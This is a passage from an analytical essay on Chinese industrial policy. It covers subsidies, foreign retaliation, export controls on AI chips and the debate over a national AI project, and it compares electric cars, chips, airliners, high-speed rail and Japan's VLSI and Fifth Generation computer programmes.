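Defenders of the policy can fairly say that some waste is unavoidable when experimenting. If nobody knows which battery will work, trying ten kinds means that most of the money goes to losers. People in the chip industry made a similar case when they spoke to Naughton, admitting that most of the many local companies would go bankrupt but saying that the Big Fund could then support the survivors. This defence works only if officials let the losers fail, and it is a weak argument for building ten copies of the same chip plant, because nobody learns much after the second or third.

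Customers benefit from low prices too, but the source of the low price matters. In the example above, a Chinese buyer saves 15,000 yuan that Chinese taxpayers have paid, so the country as a whole gains little. If the buyer lives in Brazil, Chinese taxpayers have subsidised a foreigner. Low prices bring a real gain when competition forces companies to find cheaper ways of making things, as Chinese solar manufacturers did, because prices can then stay low without the subsidy.

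Naughton offers two arguments for leniency. He writes that one should not measure the funds against a "theoretical first-best", since markets cannot price a technological future this uncertain and some extra cost is inevitable. He also points out that the Chinese government mostly pays the "full sticker price". A rich government that pays openly for something worthless loses little beyond the money, whereas a poor one that wants an industry it cannot afford resorts to hidden protection, which distorts the whole economy.

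The second argument is only partly right about China. Paying openly should avoid wider damage such as the 1.2 per cent productivity loss. That loss is smaller than the fiscal cost, as he would expect, but it is not negligible, and the stated cost leaves out the guarantees behind the funds. His first argument is stronger. The sensible comparison is with a policy China could actually have adopted, such as giving the same tax break to research in every industry.

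A rough calculation shows how large the benefits would have to be. Suppose the 1.2 per cent loss lasted ten years and then stopped. With interest at 4 per cent, and ignoring economic growth, the accumulated loss would be about 14 per cent of one year's GDP. A permanent annual gain of roughly 0.6 per cent of GDP would offset it. In the extreme case that the annual spending of 4 per cent of GDP was also a complete loss, the gain would have to be about 2.5 per cent. A general purpose technology could easily deliver that much, but gains that China could have had by waiting do not count.

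Evidence that the gain was real would include companies surviving and becoming more productive after support ended, and prices staying low without subsidies. It would also include firms that never received subsidies becoming more productive because they bought better parts or hired engineers from firms that had. Researchers could start with the Big Fund's first round, because it has stopped making new investments and is selling its holdings. A full account of its 138.7 billion yuan, including the failures, would show whether the state got its money back. If it did not, the case for the fund would depend on what Chinese chip users and engineers gained from it, which researchers would have to look for outside the fund's accounts.

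## How other countries react

China's support for its chosen industries has a cost that appears in no Chinese budget, because other governments respond to it. They tax Chinese goods, block takeovers, withhold machines or subsidise competitors. This is the international risk that Naughton warned of, and it belongs in the cost of the gamble. R, the cost of foreign reactions, comes on top of C, the extra cost of pioneering, so the gamble pays on average only if

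p × B > C + R

Other countries' reactions can also reduce the left-hand side. Closed export markets lower B, the benefit of success, and a foreign ban on selling China essential machines lowers p, the chance of success.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial Policy and Retaliatory Protection under the WTO*, estimated part of R from data on Chinese firms between 2000 and 2016. They studied duties on imports that governments consider subsidised or unfairly cheap. When a firm's subsidies rose by one percentage point of its output, its revenue grew by an extra 1.2 per cent over five years, compared with an extra 1.5 per cent had there been no duties. Feng and colleagues describe the loss as about a quarter of the benefit, although these rounded figures imply a fifth. The duties also affect other firms, because they cover every Chinese exporter of the product except those that win a lower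 rate of their own.

The data stop in 2016, before the reactions to Made in China 2025 began in earnest.

### From tariffs to export controls

From about 2013 to 2016, Chinese agencies made a major effort to buy foreign companies with valuable technology, which caused early friction with other countries. The effort faded partly because too much capital was leaving China and partly because countries such as the United States and Germany began to protect these companies. According to Naughton, China then tried harder to hire foreign engineers and let some of them work from their home countries.

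In May 2018 the White House announced measures including a 25 per cent tariff on $50 billion of Chinese goods, restrictions on Chinese investment and tighter export controls (*Statement on Steps to Protect Domestic Technology and Intellectual Property*, 2018). The tariffs took effect that July and August on about 1,100 types of product. China answered each round of American tariffs with its own, and by the end of 2024 the average American tariff on Chinese goods was above 23 per cent. The US government also reformed its screening of foreign investment, a change Rhodium Group describes as an attempt to stop Chinese buyers from acquiring critical technologies.

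In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. Export controls like these can prevent a Chinese company from making a product at all, whereas a tariff makes the product more expensive abroad.

The European Union acted later, in October 2024, imposing five-year duties of 17.0 to 35.3 per cent on battery electric cars from China, with a rate of 7.8 per cent for Tesla, according to Agence Europe's *EU definitively imposes customs duties of up to 35%*. The duties did not cover hybrids. In October 2026 European officials said China would more than halve its hybrid exports and make concessions on rare earths and market access, according to The Irish Times' *EU and China strike deal to curb car exports* (2026). The following month the European Commission imposed provisional quotas on certain hybrids,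 as EUbusiness reported in *Commission imposes provisional import quotas on hybrid cars* (2026). Brazil, Mexico, Turkey and other middle-income countries have also acted, according to the Council on Geostrategy.

Some governments responded by subsidising their own firms. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised nearly $280 billion for research and chipmaking. Lin and Zhu (2025) found that even before the Act, between 2010 and 2021, American firms in the industries that Made in China 2025 targeted were more likely to receive federal subsidies. This doesn't prove that the United States was imitating China, because American officials might have favoured advanced industries anyway.

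### How much of this the plan provoked

The strongest evidence that other countries reacted to Made in China 2025 comes from the first American tariffs. *Trade Wars and Industrial Policy Competitions* (Ju, Ma and colleagues, 2023) found that these tariffs fell mainly on industries in the programme. They were unrelated to the size of imports and did not focus on phones and personal computers, the largest American imports from China. A government that only wanted to reduce its trade deficit would have targeted the largest imports.

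Made in China 2025 can explain which goods the US tariffs hit, but not necessarily why the US imposed them. The US Trade Representative's *Section 301 Investigation Fact Sheet* lists other complaints, including forced technology transfer, unfair licensing rules, state-directed takeovers and hacking. Some of these practices began before the plan, since foreign train makers were already handing over technology in the 2000s. In April 2025 President Trump also announced a tariff of at least 10 per cent on nearly all imports, regardless of country. He would probably have found grounds for a trade dispute with China even without the plan.

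The United States continued to object to the plan after Chinese officials stopped using its name. The US trade representative's office concluded in an updated report that China had deliberately played down its technology policies while still targeting the same industries, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Releases Updated Section 301 Report on China's Policies and Practices*.

The European duties respond directly to subsidies, which they are legally meant to offset. But China had supported electric cars since 2001, so the 2015 plan is responsible for only some of those subsidies. The plan is even less closely linked to the chip controls. American officials justified those mainly by the military uses of advanced computing, and Chinese progress in AI would have worried them even without the plan. R is therefore much larger for China's technology policy as a whole, which is what Naughton criticised,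 than for Made in China 2025 alone.

R looks modest for tariffs compared with the possible benefits. Ju and colleagues built a model of world trade in which industries become more efficient as they grow. In the model, China gains 2.47 per cent in economic welfare if it gives the plan's sectors the best uniform subsidy, about 8 per cent of sales. A tariff war over those sectors lowers welfare by 0.25 per cent in China and 0.02 per cent in the United States. The estimated gain from subsidies is high because it assumes that officials choose the ideal rate. The effects are much smaller with the direct subsidies that Ju and colleagues could observe, and studies of Chinese companies found no clear improvement in productivity.

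The United States also gains from China's subsidy in this model, by 0.44 per cent, mainly because components become cheaper. This doesn't show that the American reaction was irrational, because the model assumes that workers can move freely between industries and leaves out national security, so it misses much of what American politicians were worried about. A country planning a large technology programme should therefore not expect rivals to tolerate it just because they would be slightly richer on average.

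### Whether chip controls delayed China or spurred it on

The export controls may have both held back Chinese chipmaking, as supporters say, and made Chinese leaders more determined to do without foreign suppliers, as critics say.

There is good evidence of a delay in Chinese chipmaking. Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, still depends on 5- to 7-nanometre manufacturing processes, according to the research group Epoch AI, while manufacturers abroad have moved to more advanced ones. Not all of this gap is due to export controls, because Chinese factories were already behind when the controls began.

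The claim about determination is harder to assess. Naughton saw chip investment rise after the trade war began and the United States sanctioned Huawei. But he thought this would change little, because Chinese chipmakers "essentially had unlimited funding already". Chinese leaders had wanted self-sufficiency in chips for years, so foreign pressure could not make them much more determined.

The controls did give Chinese chipmakers customers. Without them, Chinese AI developers would mostly buy from the American company Nvidia, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep preferring Western chips for training for at least a few years, but may accept the extra cost of Chinese ones when Western chips are hard to get. An American export ban therefore helps Huawei much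 as a Chinese import barrier would. It also gives Huawei's engineers demanding users who find the faults, which a subsidy cannot do.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips now run popular AI models and are starting to train them. But running a finished model is easier than training a new one, and neither shows that Huawei can make enough chips.

### The gap in computing power

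Huawei runs an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI believes uses Huawei's own Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, puts the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of power for its computers. It expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028, with 351 megawatts and a total cost of $13.3 billion. Cost and electrical power would roughly double while computing power rose by about three-quarters, so the average cost per unit of computing would increase.

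China has plenty of electricity for such sites but is short of chips, largely because it lacks enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it data quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

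On this forecast, Huawei makes rapid progress in memory but loses much of the benefit because its processors fall further behind. It hopes to compensate by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chip built that way is not due until 2030. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei obtained ten times its domestic memory supply through smuggling in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

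These ratios describe what the two companies make, but Chinese developers can use more than Huawei makes because they also buy Western chips when they can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028. The export controls therefore limit China only while American officials maintain them, and by May 2026 those officials had loosened the controls, as Dubach (2026) noted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

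Money may not be enough for a government thinking of funding frontier AI. China has the money, engineers and power stations, but another country's export policy still affects how large a model Chinese companies can train. A smaller country that buys all its AI chips abroad would be more exposed to such policies.

### Whether a national AI project would start a race

A publicly funded frontier AI project could secure a lead over rival countries, but it could also provoke them into building their own, or into theft and sabotage.

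In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for an American project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to take charge of building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and Congress would supply trillions of dollars.

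Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war. He thought a private company could not keep such a lead, because Chinese spies could copy the finished model. In his view, only a government could vet the staff, move the researchers to a secure site and defend the data centres against attack. He also thought a secure lead would make the technology safer. A single project that was well ahead could delay its next model by three months to investigate a warning sign, whereas competing companies would fear losing their place.

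In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission similarly urged Congress to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) described the leading American laboratories as vulnerable to sabotage and almost certainly penetrated by Chinese spies, but it also warned that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

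If Chinese leaders are already developing AI as fast as their chips allow, an American project can't speed them up much, but if they aren't, it could create the rival it was meant to beat. Aschenbrenner thought they would probably have launched a formidable effort by the time the American project began, but he didn't show that they would do so regardless of American policy.

Chessen and Martell argued in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that a secret military project could set off a race that the United States might lose. Training large models requires data centres and power stations, and China is good at building both. It was adding generating capacity about five times as fast as the United States, and planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035. Their argument about energy is weaker while China is shorter of chips than of power, as Huawei's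 shortage of memory suggests it is. They also think AGI will resemble a general-purpose technology more than a single weapon, so a country would gain most by using it widely.

Chessen and Martell want an open civilian effort, publicly funded and modelled on the Apollo Moon programme. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, equivalent to $100 billion today. Openness would probably help to spread the technology, but it is less likely to reassure China, since Apollo was itself part of a race with the Soviet Union. Similarly, China gave its industrial policy a milder name after 2018, but this did not persuade American officials that its aims had changed.

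Another objection is that there may be no secret to protect. A government could keep the atomic bomb from rivals by controlling a few difficult steps, but *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions whether AI has any step that China could not reproduce. The best candidate is the supply of advanced chips, which the US government can restrict through export controls without running a laboratory. Those controls would not stop anyone from stealing a finished model.

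*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI under government regulation, with stakes open to foreign governments and citizens, including Chinese ones. In one version, a single country could own up to 20 per cent. Rivals who expect profits and some influence would have less reason to race or to be hostile. For this to work, the US government would have to promise never to seize the company, and China would have to believe it. Since 2018, however, American policy has moved towards keeping Chinese investors out of even much less sensitive businesses.

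Dubach found that by May 2026 the companies had not merged and Congress had not provided trillions. Aschenbrenner's deadline of 2027 or 2028 had not yet passed, so his forecast of a government takeover could still come true. It is not yet known how China would respond to a takeover.

Made in China 2025 is only a partial guide to how China might respond to an American AI project, because its opponents used tariffs and export controls, not sabotage. China would have fewer peaceful ways to slow the project than the United States has had to slow Chinese chipmaking. It does not control the supply of advanced chips, and its own shortage of them limits how quickly it could build a rival. Theft would be a cheaper way to keep up, and sabotage could gain it time. The United States could not easily hide the project, since Epoch estimated Horinger's capacity partly from satellite pictures. Putting the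 best researchers and chips in a few places would make them easier to guard but would also leave an attacker fewer targets to find.

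## Why many competing firms did better than single large projects

The Chinese government has spent heavily on both electric cars and airliners. Hundreds of companies tried to make the cars, but the government gave the job of building large airliners to a single state-owned firm, COMAC. Chinese electric cars now sell around the world, while COMAC's C919 flies only for Chinese airlines.

In his 2025 testimony, Naughton offered an explanation for results like these. The government first shelters a new industry, and many bold entrepreneurs enter because it is cheap to do so. They build more factories than the market needs. Many firms lose money, and only the fastest-moving survive what he calls a tournament. Officials usually help the winners take over the losers. By then the winners have learned to expand quickly, and their costs keep falling as their total output grows. A few become national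 champions without anyone having had to pick them in advance.

### How electric cars got past the planners

Chinese officials originally wanted very few carmakers. In the 1980s, Volkswagen and others told them that a carmaker had to produce at least 150,000 cars a year to be efficient. China's market was below a million, so officials calculated that it could support four to six large firms and drew up a short list of approved ones. Fengming Lu, a political scientist at the Australian National University, tells this history in ChinaTalk's *The Rise of China’s Electric Vehicle Industry* (2026). The approved firms were state-owned and mostly worked with foreign partners, and they never stopped depending on those partners' brands and technology.

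Cities not on the list found ways around it. Wuhu, a little-known city in Anhui province, used bank loans and 200 million yuan from selling a cement works to start a carmaker called Chery. It bought a second-hand engine assembly line from Ford in Britain. Chery had no national licence and could sell only within Anhui, so it put Anhui number plates on cars it sold in distant Chengdu, until the police there objected. Geely, Great Wall and BYD also entered despite rules meant to keep them out. The welcome for entrepreneurs, which is the first step in Naughton's account, therefore came largely from local governments, against the central government's wishes.

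The switch to electric cars was more deliberate. Wan Gang, a former Audi engineer who became science minister, saw it as a way to avoid competing with foreign firms on engines. In an early pilot programme, the government asked ten cities, and later thirty, to put at least 1,000 electric vehicles each into service, mostly as taxis and buses. BYD, which began by making batteries for toys and power tools, offered to build factories in cities that bought its vehicles. Shenzhen filled its taxi fleet with BYD cars, which Lu says were not very good. Orders like these kept BYD in business through the 2010s, when it sold about 30,000 vehicles a month, about a tenth of what it sells now.

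In *The Power of Innovation*, Kennedy (2026) estimates that government support for electric vehicles came to at least $231 billion by 2023. More than half of that was sales tax waived for buyers. Support fell from 42 per cent of the value of sales in 2009–2017 to 11 per cent in 2023, and from $13,860 per vehicle in 2018 to $4,764 in 2023. But annual support still rose from $17 billion to $45 billion because sales grew so fast. The figures leave out local rebates, cheap land and cities' investments in carmakers.

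From 2018, two changes put more pressure on the companies. Carmakers whose fleets had too few clean vehicles had to buy credits from those with more, so petrol car makers began to pay part of the subsidy. The government also let Tesla open a wholly owned factory in Shanghai, partly to force Chinese firms to improve. Protection had helped the early entrants, but it would have helped them less if it had lasted.

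### When cities rescue the losers

In 2014 and 2015 the government began to allow private start-ups to make cars. Lu counts 60 or 70 electric car start-ups in the years that followed, many of which soon ran out of cash. NIO nearly did too, but in 2020 the city of Hefei, where it has its factory, rescued it by buying about 7 billion yuan of its shares. The city sold them around a year later for three or four times as much.

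Other cities tried to repeat Hefei's success. Ningbo put about 10 billion yuan into Zeekr, a Geely brand. Yichun, a fairly poor city with large lithium deposits, invested in Neta, whose bankruptcy cost the city at least several billion yuan. Lu says this rush added to overcapacity just as the central government was trying to reduce it.

NIO's rescue fits poorly with the idea of a tournament. Without Hefei's money, NIO would probably have lost, so its survival depended partly on where it had built its factory. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Manie in *Kyle Chan on China's industrial dynamics* that local officials win promotion by pointing to new factories, which gives companies a reason to pursue volume over profit. Mergers are difficult for similar reasons. An attempt to combine the state-owned carmakers Changan and Dongfeng stalled after about a year because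 neither company's home city would give way. Competition removes weak firms in China, but more slowly and at greater public expense than Naughton's outline suggests.

Government policy also deserves some of the credit. Xing, Liu and Zhang argue that the industry succeeded because market competition and government policy reinforced each other. Chan, like Naughton, also credits the government's persistence. That persistence is consistent with the tournament, because someone has to keep funding a tournament until there is a winner.

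### Why costs fall with experience

Workers and engineers get better at making something as they make more of it. Economists measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which the cost of a unit falls each time total production to date doubles. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a learning rate of 9.2 per cent for electric car batteries. That figure excludes savings from larger scale, cheaper materials and industry-wide improvements in technology.

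Suppose a company's first batch of batteries costs $100 per unit. After production has doubled n times, the cost is

100 × 0.908ⁿ

| Batches made so far | Doublings | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $100 |
| 2 | 1 | $91 |
| 4 | 2 | $82 |
| 64 | 6 | $56 |
| 1,024 | 10 | $38 |

Battery costs fell by more than 90 per cent in a decade. At this rate, learning alone would have required about 24 doublings of total output to cut costs that much, or a roughly 16-million-fold increase. Much of the fall must therefore have had other causes.

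The example also reveals a tension in Naughton's explanation. If sixteen companies share the 1,024 batches equally and each learns only from its own work, each makes 64 batches and its batteries cost $56, almost 50% more than if one company made them all. If only experience mattered, one large producer would be better. The argument for starting with sixteen must be that nobody knows which of them is best, or that competition makes them all try harder. Once the best ones are known, keeping the rest in business is expensive. Splitting production raises costs less if engineers change jobs and take what they know with them.

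China helped its battery makers gain experience by shutting out foreign rivals. Between 2015 and 2019, its list of recommended battery suppliers excluded Samsung, LG and Panasonic, according to Rhodium Group. Because buyers' subsidies depended on using Chinese batteries, BYD and the battery maker CATL expanded quickly, and their costs fell faster than those of Panasonic and Samsung, according to SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies*. Barwick and colleagues find that these gains came at the expense of consumers and foreign suppliers, and estimate that the same rule would have left China worse off overall if it had started five years later. Protection worked here because it came while Chinese firms were still catching up.

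Subsidies for buyers had a larger effect for the same reason. They increased sales, which gave battery makers more experience and made the next cars cheaper. According to a University of Chicago summary of the research, subsidies raised worldwide electric car sales by 170 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent if there had been no learning.

Solar panels followed a similar path. State banks lent to panel makers, and local governments grouped them with their suppliers in industrial parks. Guangzhou moved existing firms out to make room, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. A panel maker can test a change on the factory floor and soon see whether it saves money. Naughton notes that making panels involves no scientific secrets, and suggests inviting Chinese firms to build factories in the United States so that Americans can learn from them.

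### Why chips and airliners lagged

A modern chip factory has to start large, with a huge range of machines installed at once and coordinated very precisely. Much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. Naughton thinks China generally lacks management this detailed, and he sees the government's reliance on Huawei to organise much of the chip supply chain as a sign that officials cannot do it themselves.

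The effect is visible in SMIC's yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Kennedy reports yields of 20 to 40 per cent, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader. At a yield of 30 per cent, SMIC would need three times as many wafers as TSMC for the same number of working chips. Some of that gap is due to export controls, which force SMIC to make its most advanced chips with older machines.

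China also had little leverage over foreign chipmakers. Its export factories needed foreign chips, so officials were unwilling to block imports as a way to make sellers hand over their best technology. Many foreign firms built factories in China, but mostly for less advanced chips.

Memory chips are a partial exception. China launched three memory companies in 2016, and one of them, YMTC, now makes flash memory fairly close to that of Samsung and SK Hynix. Foreign firms still met most of China's demand for memory in 2022, so memory is not yet a success like batteries. But it shows that a few state-backed companies can make rapid progress even when entry costs billions. Naughton's statement that China has repeatedly failed to create chip champions is too sweeping when applied to memory chips.

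Airliners have been even harder to develop. In the early 1980s Chinese engineers built three Y-10 jets, modelled on the Boeing 707, before safety worries ended the project. A later partnership with the American manufacturer McDonnell Douglas also failed. The government founded COMAC in 2008 with 19 billion yuan, but its C919 still arrived years late.

Airliner makers get few chances to learn from mistakes. Manufacturers sell a few thousand planes a year but tens of millions of cars. A carmaker can sell a mediocre model and improve the next one, as BYD did, but a serious crash could end the C919 programme. Engines are especially difficult because engineers need thousands of hours of tests and flights to learn how the metal in the blades behaves at high temperatures and altitudes. Foreign suppliers still provide 90 per cent of the C919's components and 72 per cent of its avionics, the electronics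 that pilots use to fly it.

COMAC hired several hundred foreign specialists to help it catch up, but Kennedy's interviewees said that managers gave the specialists little authority and even separated them from their Chinese colleagues. The drug industry also depends on scarce expertise and has powerful foreign leaders, but most founders of the top Chinese drug companies had studied in the West and worked for large drug companies there. As founders, they had the authority to use what they had learned. China's share of the world's clinical trials rose from 25 per cent in 2019 to 39 per cent in 2023.

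Kennedy doubts that firms such as Huawei or Alibaba would do much better than COMAC at building an airliner, because their experience of constant small improvements would not carry over easily. Two manufacturers dominate the world market, which leaves little room for several firms to compete. COMAC's monopoly and bureaucracy probably made things worse, but nobody can separate their effect from the difficulty of building an airliner.

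### High-speed rail and the case for coordination

Chen and Tang (2025) offer a rival explanation in *When China’s Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn’t*. They argue that industrial policy succeeds only when one powerful agency can coordinate ministries, local governments, companies and researchers. They cite high-speed rail as a success and petrol cars as a failure.

Before 2004 Chinese manufacturers could not build trains that ran faster than 200 kilometres an hour. The Ministry of Railways took control of its regional bureaus' purchasing and became the only buyer in a huge market. It required foreign train makers to work through joint ventures with Chinese firms, and paid them only after checking that the Chinese engineers had mastered the technology. German, French and Japanese companies competed for the orders. When China bought a Siemens design in 2005, it negotiated the price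 of each train down from 350 million yuan to 250 million, and the technology fee from €390 million to €80 million.

The ministry then made three Chinese manufacturers compete on technical performance and allowed them a profit margin of about 15 per cent so that they could afford research. It also brought in universities and laboratories. By 2015 China had its own train that could run at 350 kilometres an hour.

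Responsibility for petrol cars, by contrast, passed between an industry association, a state-owned company and minor government departments, none of which could control local governments. China had about 120 carmakers between 1994 and 2014. They bid against one another for foreign technology, which strengthened the sellers' position. In 2001, 60 per cent of them made fewer than 5,000 vehicles a year, far too few to pay for serious research.

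Petrol cars are the hardest case for Naughton's explanation. The industry had many entrants and fierce competition, but China still produced no world-class manufacturer for two decades, so competition alone is not enough.

But electric cars are just as much a problem for Chen and Tang's argument. They call a powerful lead agency a necessary condition, yet the electric car industry succeeded without anything like the Ministry of Railways, and while cities were still defying or outbidding one another. The technology had changed, though, and *The Demise of the Global ICE Industry* explains that new firms can displace established ones during such a revolution because the old leaders' advantages belong to the old technology. CSIS's *Industrial Policy Without Illusions* similarly attributes China's success partly to choosing a technology that foreign carmakers hesitated to adopt.

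The ministry's success also depended on competition, first between foreign sellers and then between Chinese manufacturers. It centralised purchasing but left manufacturing to several firms. This arrangement suits trains, which a national railway buys, but no ministry could have bought cars for millions of drivers. Chen and Tang say their finding applies best to complex, expensive and concentrated industries in which a country is catching up.

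### What money can and cannot buy

Naughton says Chinese firms did well where entry was easy, while Rhodium Group found that they often did well in industries with high capital needs. These findings can both be true if the obstacle to entry is money, because the state can supply it. Chinese shipyards, for example, received 624 billion yuan (about $91 billion) in subsidies between 2006 and 2013. A new shipyard is expensive, but its owners could learn from a long-established industry.

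Money helps less when an industry lacks knowledge that a few firms keep to themselves. China's advanced chip industry had lavish funding and an enormous home market, two of the conditions Rhodium Group links to success, but still lagged. Buyers of industrial robots received generous subsidies, but Japanese and European firms kept their lead in the most complex models. Rhodium says only that successful industries met one or more of its conditions, so its list cannot predict which industries will fail.

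The space programme shows that the state can also run a difficult project itself, at least when the government is the main customer and can define success in advance. It does not show that the state can keep costs down. The government opened the launch industry to private firms in 2014, and by 2023 about a quarter of Chinese launches were commercial, but Chinese launch companies still had no reusable rocket when the Commission reviewed them in 2025.

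### Conditions to check on another technology

| Organisation | Where it worked | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Many competing firms with public support | Electric cars, batteries, solar panels | Several firms can afford to build a working product. They sell enough units to find and correct mistakes quickly. Foreign leaders' experience gives them little protection. Weak firms eventually close. |
| One public buyer and a few competing makers | High-speed trains | A working design already exists. At least two owners are willing to sell it. The state controls most purchases. |
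| A state-run project | Lunar and Mars missions, satellite navigation | Engineers can tell whether they have reached the goal without waiting for sales. The state is the main customer and accepts a high cost. |
| No clear success yet | Large airliners, the most advanced chips | A few firms hold essential know-how and will not share it. Entry is very expensive, and learning from mistakes is slow or dangerous. |

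These conditions come from the same industries they are meant to explain, so a fair test needs a different industry, and humanoid robots may provide one. China is moving support from industrial robots to humanoid ones, which have no long-established leaders and use many of the same parts as electric cars. If the first row is right, Chinese firms should do better with humanoid robots than they did with industrial ones. If Chinese humanoid robot makers get the same support and still depend on foreign firms for the best components, the absence of an established leader matters less than the history of electric cars suggests.

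## What earlier state programmes show about pioneering

If Naughton is right that a pioneer has nobody to copy, governments should do worse at pioneering than at catching up. In *The Challenges of Chinese Industrial Policy*, Branstetter and Li give another reason to expect this: officials often cannot measure exactly what they want from companies, and companies and local governments exploit this. An official can compare a Chinese airliner with an Airbus, but has much less to compare a product with when nothing like it has ever existed.

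The evidence on this from China's own industries is mixed, and many of them are still changing, so it helps to look at older programmes that have finished. Japan is a good place to start because one ministry ran a project of each kind within a few years.

### Japan's chip project

In 1976 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba to develop very large-scale integrated circuits (VLSI), chips that hold far more transistors than earlier ones. The aim was to catch up with IBM. The main technical task was to draw finer circuit patterns with beams of electrons.

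METI, MITI's successor, says the project cost about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, or 40 per cent. The National Academies, in *"Hybrid" Organizations*, put the government's share at 60 per cent and add that the companies had to repay the government if they profited from the technology. On either figure, the companies risked a lot of their own money. They did most of the research in their own laboratories, and a joint laboratory worked on problems where they did not compete.

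Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28 per cent in 1975 to 52 per cent in 1988. METI also reports that products using the project's results had sales of more than 2.2 trillion yen over five years from 1983, about thirty times what the project cost. But that figure is for sales, not profits, the five companies would have sold many chips anyway, and METI is judging its own predecessor. Still, the project was cheap. Subsidies to the participants were at most 0.5 per cent of their sales, compared with 1.3 to 4.1 per cent at Chinese chip companies between 2009 and 2017.

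The project succeeded, but according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*, it also became a major source of trade friction with the United States, whose officials objected to Japan targeting a particular industry.

### The Fifth Generation and its bet on logic

By 1979 Japanese computers were nearly as good as any in the world, and MITI began to plan something more original. Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the resulting project, describes a deliberate move from catching up to leading, "with all its inherent risks" (reproduced in Kahaner, 1993, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*). Planners held well over a hundred meetings before the project began in 1982. They wanted computers that could reason from stored knowledge and talk with people in ordinary language.

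An ordinary program is a list of steps, and most computers of the time carried them out one after another. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, asks a question and leaves the computer to find the answer. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Ken's parent and Ken is Yumi's parent, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. If the programmer asks who Yumi's grandparent is, the computer can work out that it is Aiko.

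Real questions might involve thousands of rules, so the planners wanted about a thousand processors to work on a question in parallel. A logic language would link the software to specially designed hardware. They aimed for 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences a second. They were betting that useful knowledge could be written as rules, that parallel machines were the best way to process it, and that special hardware would beat ordinary hardware.

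MITI had hoped that companies would pay half the cost of the Fifth Generation project, but they contributed nothing, according to *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (Cusumano, 1989). Eight companies sent researchers at the government's expense, but only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, showed much enthusiasm. The final cost was 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The government therefore spent nearly twice as much on the Fifth Generation as METI says it spent on the chip project.

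The project's first problem was its programming language. The researchers began with Prolog, the best-known logic language, but its inventors had designed it for computers that do one thing at a time. The researchers had to develop a new language for parallel machines, and Furukawa considers this language the project's most important achievement.

The hardware was a more serious problem. Haridi and Sundström write in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that the computer industry moved clearly towards general-purpose machines from 1985, and that the project was not flexible enough to follow. Makers of general-purpose chips sold enough of them to pay for continual improvements, and a research institute building a few special machines could not keep up. The project's larger programs also ran only on its own machines, so few outsiders could use them. Its researchers tried to fix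 this in a follow-up project that began in 1993, but most potential users had gone elsewhere by then.

Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had believed in the approach, says in his evaluation, *Report*, that the project reached its technological goals and showed that logic programming was practical, but did not show that it was better than the alternatives. Shapiro partly blames the "artificial setup" in which researchers wrote the applications themselves, without customers who needed them. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, found that most foreign researchers admired the project's vision and saw the lack of commercially competitive hardware as its main failure.

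In June 1992 the Japanese government offered the Fifth Generation project's software free to anyone who wanted it. Japan's ability to stay the course had become a liability, according to a New York Times article reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Patience helped China with electric cars because batteries kept getting better, but it did not help Japan's project because the alternative was improving faster.

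Parts of the bet look better today. Large AI models run on thousands of processors working in parallel, many of them specialised. But the models learn from examples rather than relying on rules written by people. A government that had foreseen the importance of parallel computing could still have spent all its money on the wrong software.

MITI did badly at much less ambitious software projects as well as at pioneering ones, so its record does not clearly show that it was good at catching up and bad at pioneering. Between 1970 and 1978 one of its agencies spent 10 billion yen on ready-made programs that few customers wanted. From 1973 MITI gave 3 billion yen to 40 software companies to write standard program parts, but this produced little or no appealing software. It did better with a ten-year project on recognising Japanese characters, which helped Toshiba and Fujitsu build machines that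 read addresses for the post office. Having a definite use for the result may have mattered as much as whether the technology was new.

### Strategic Computing
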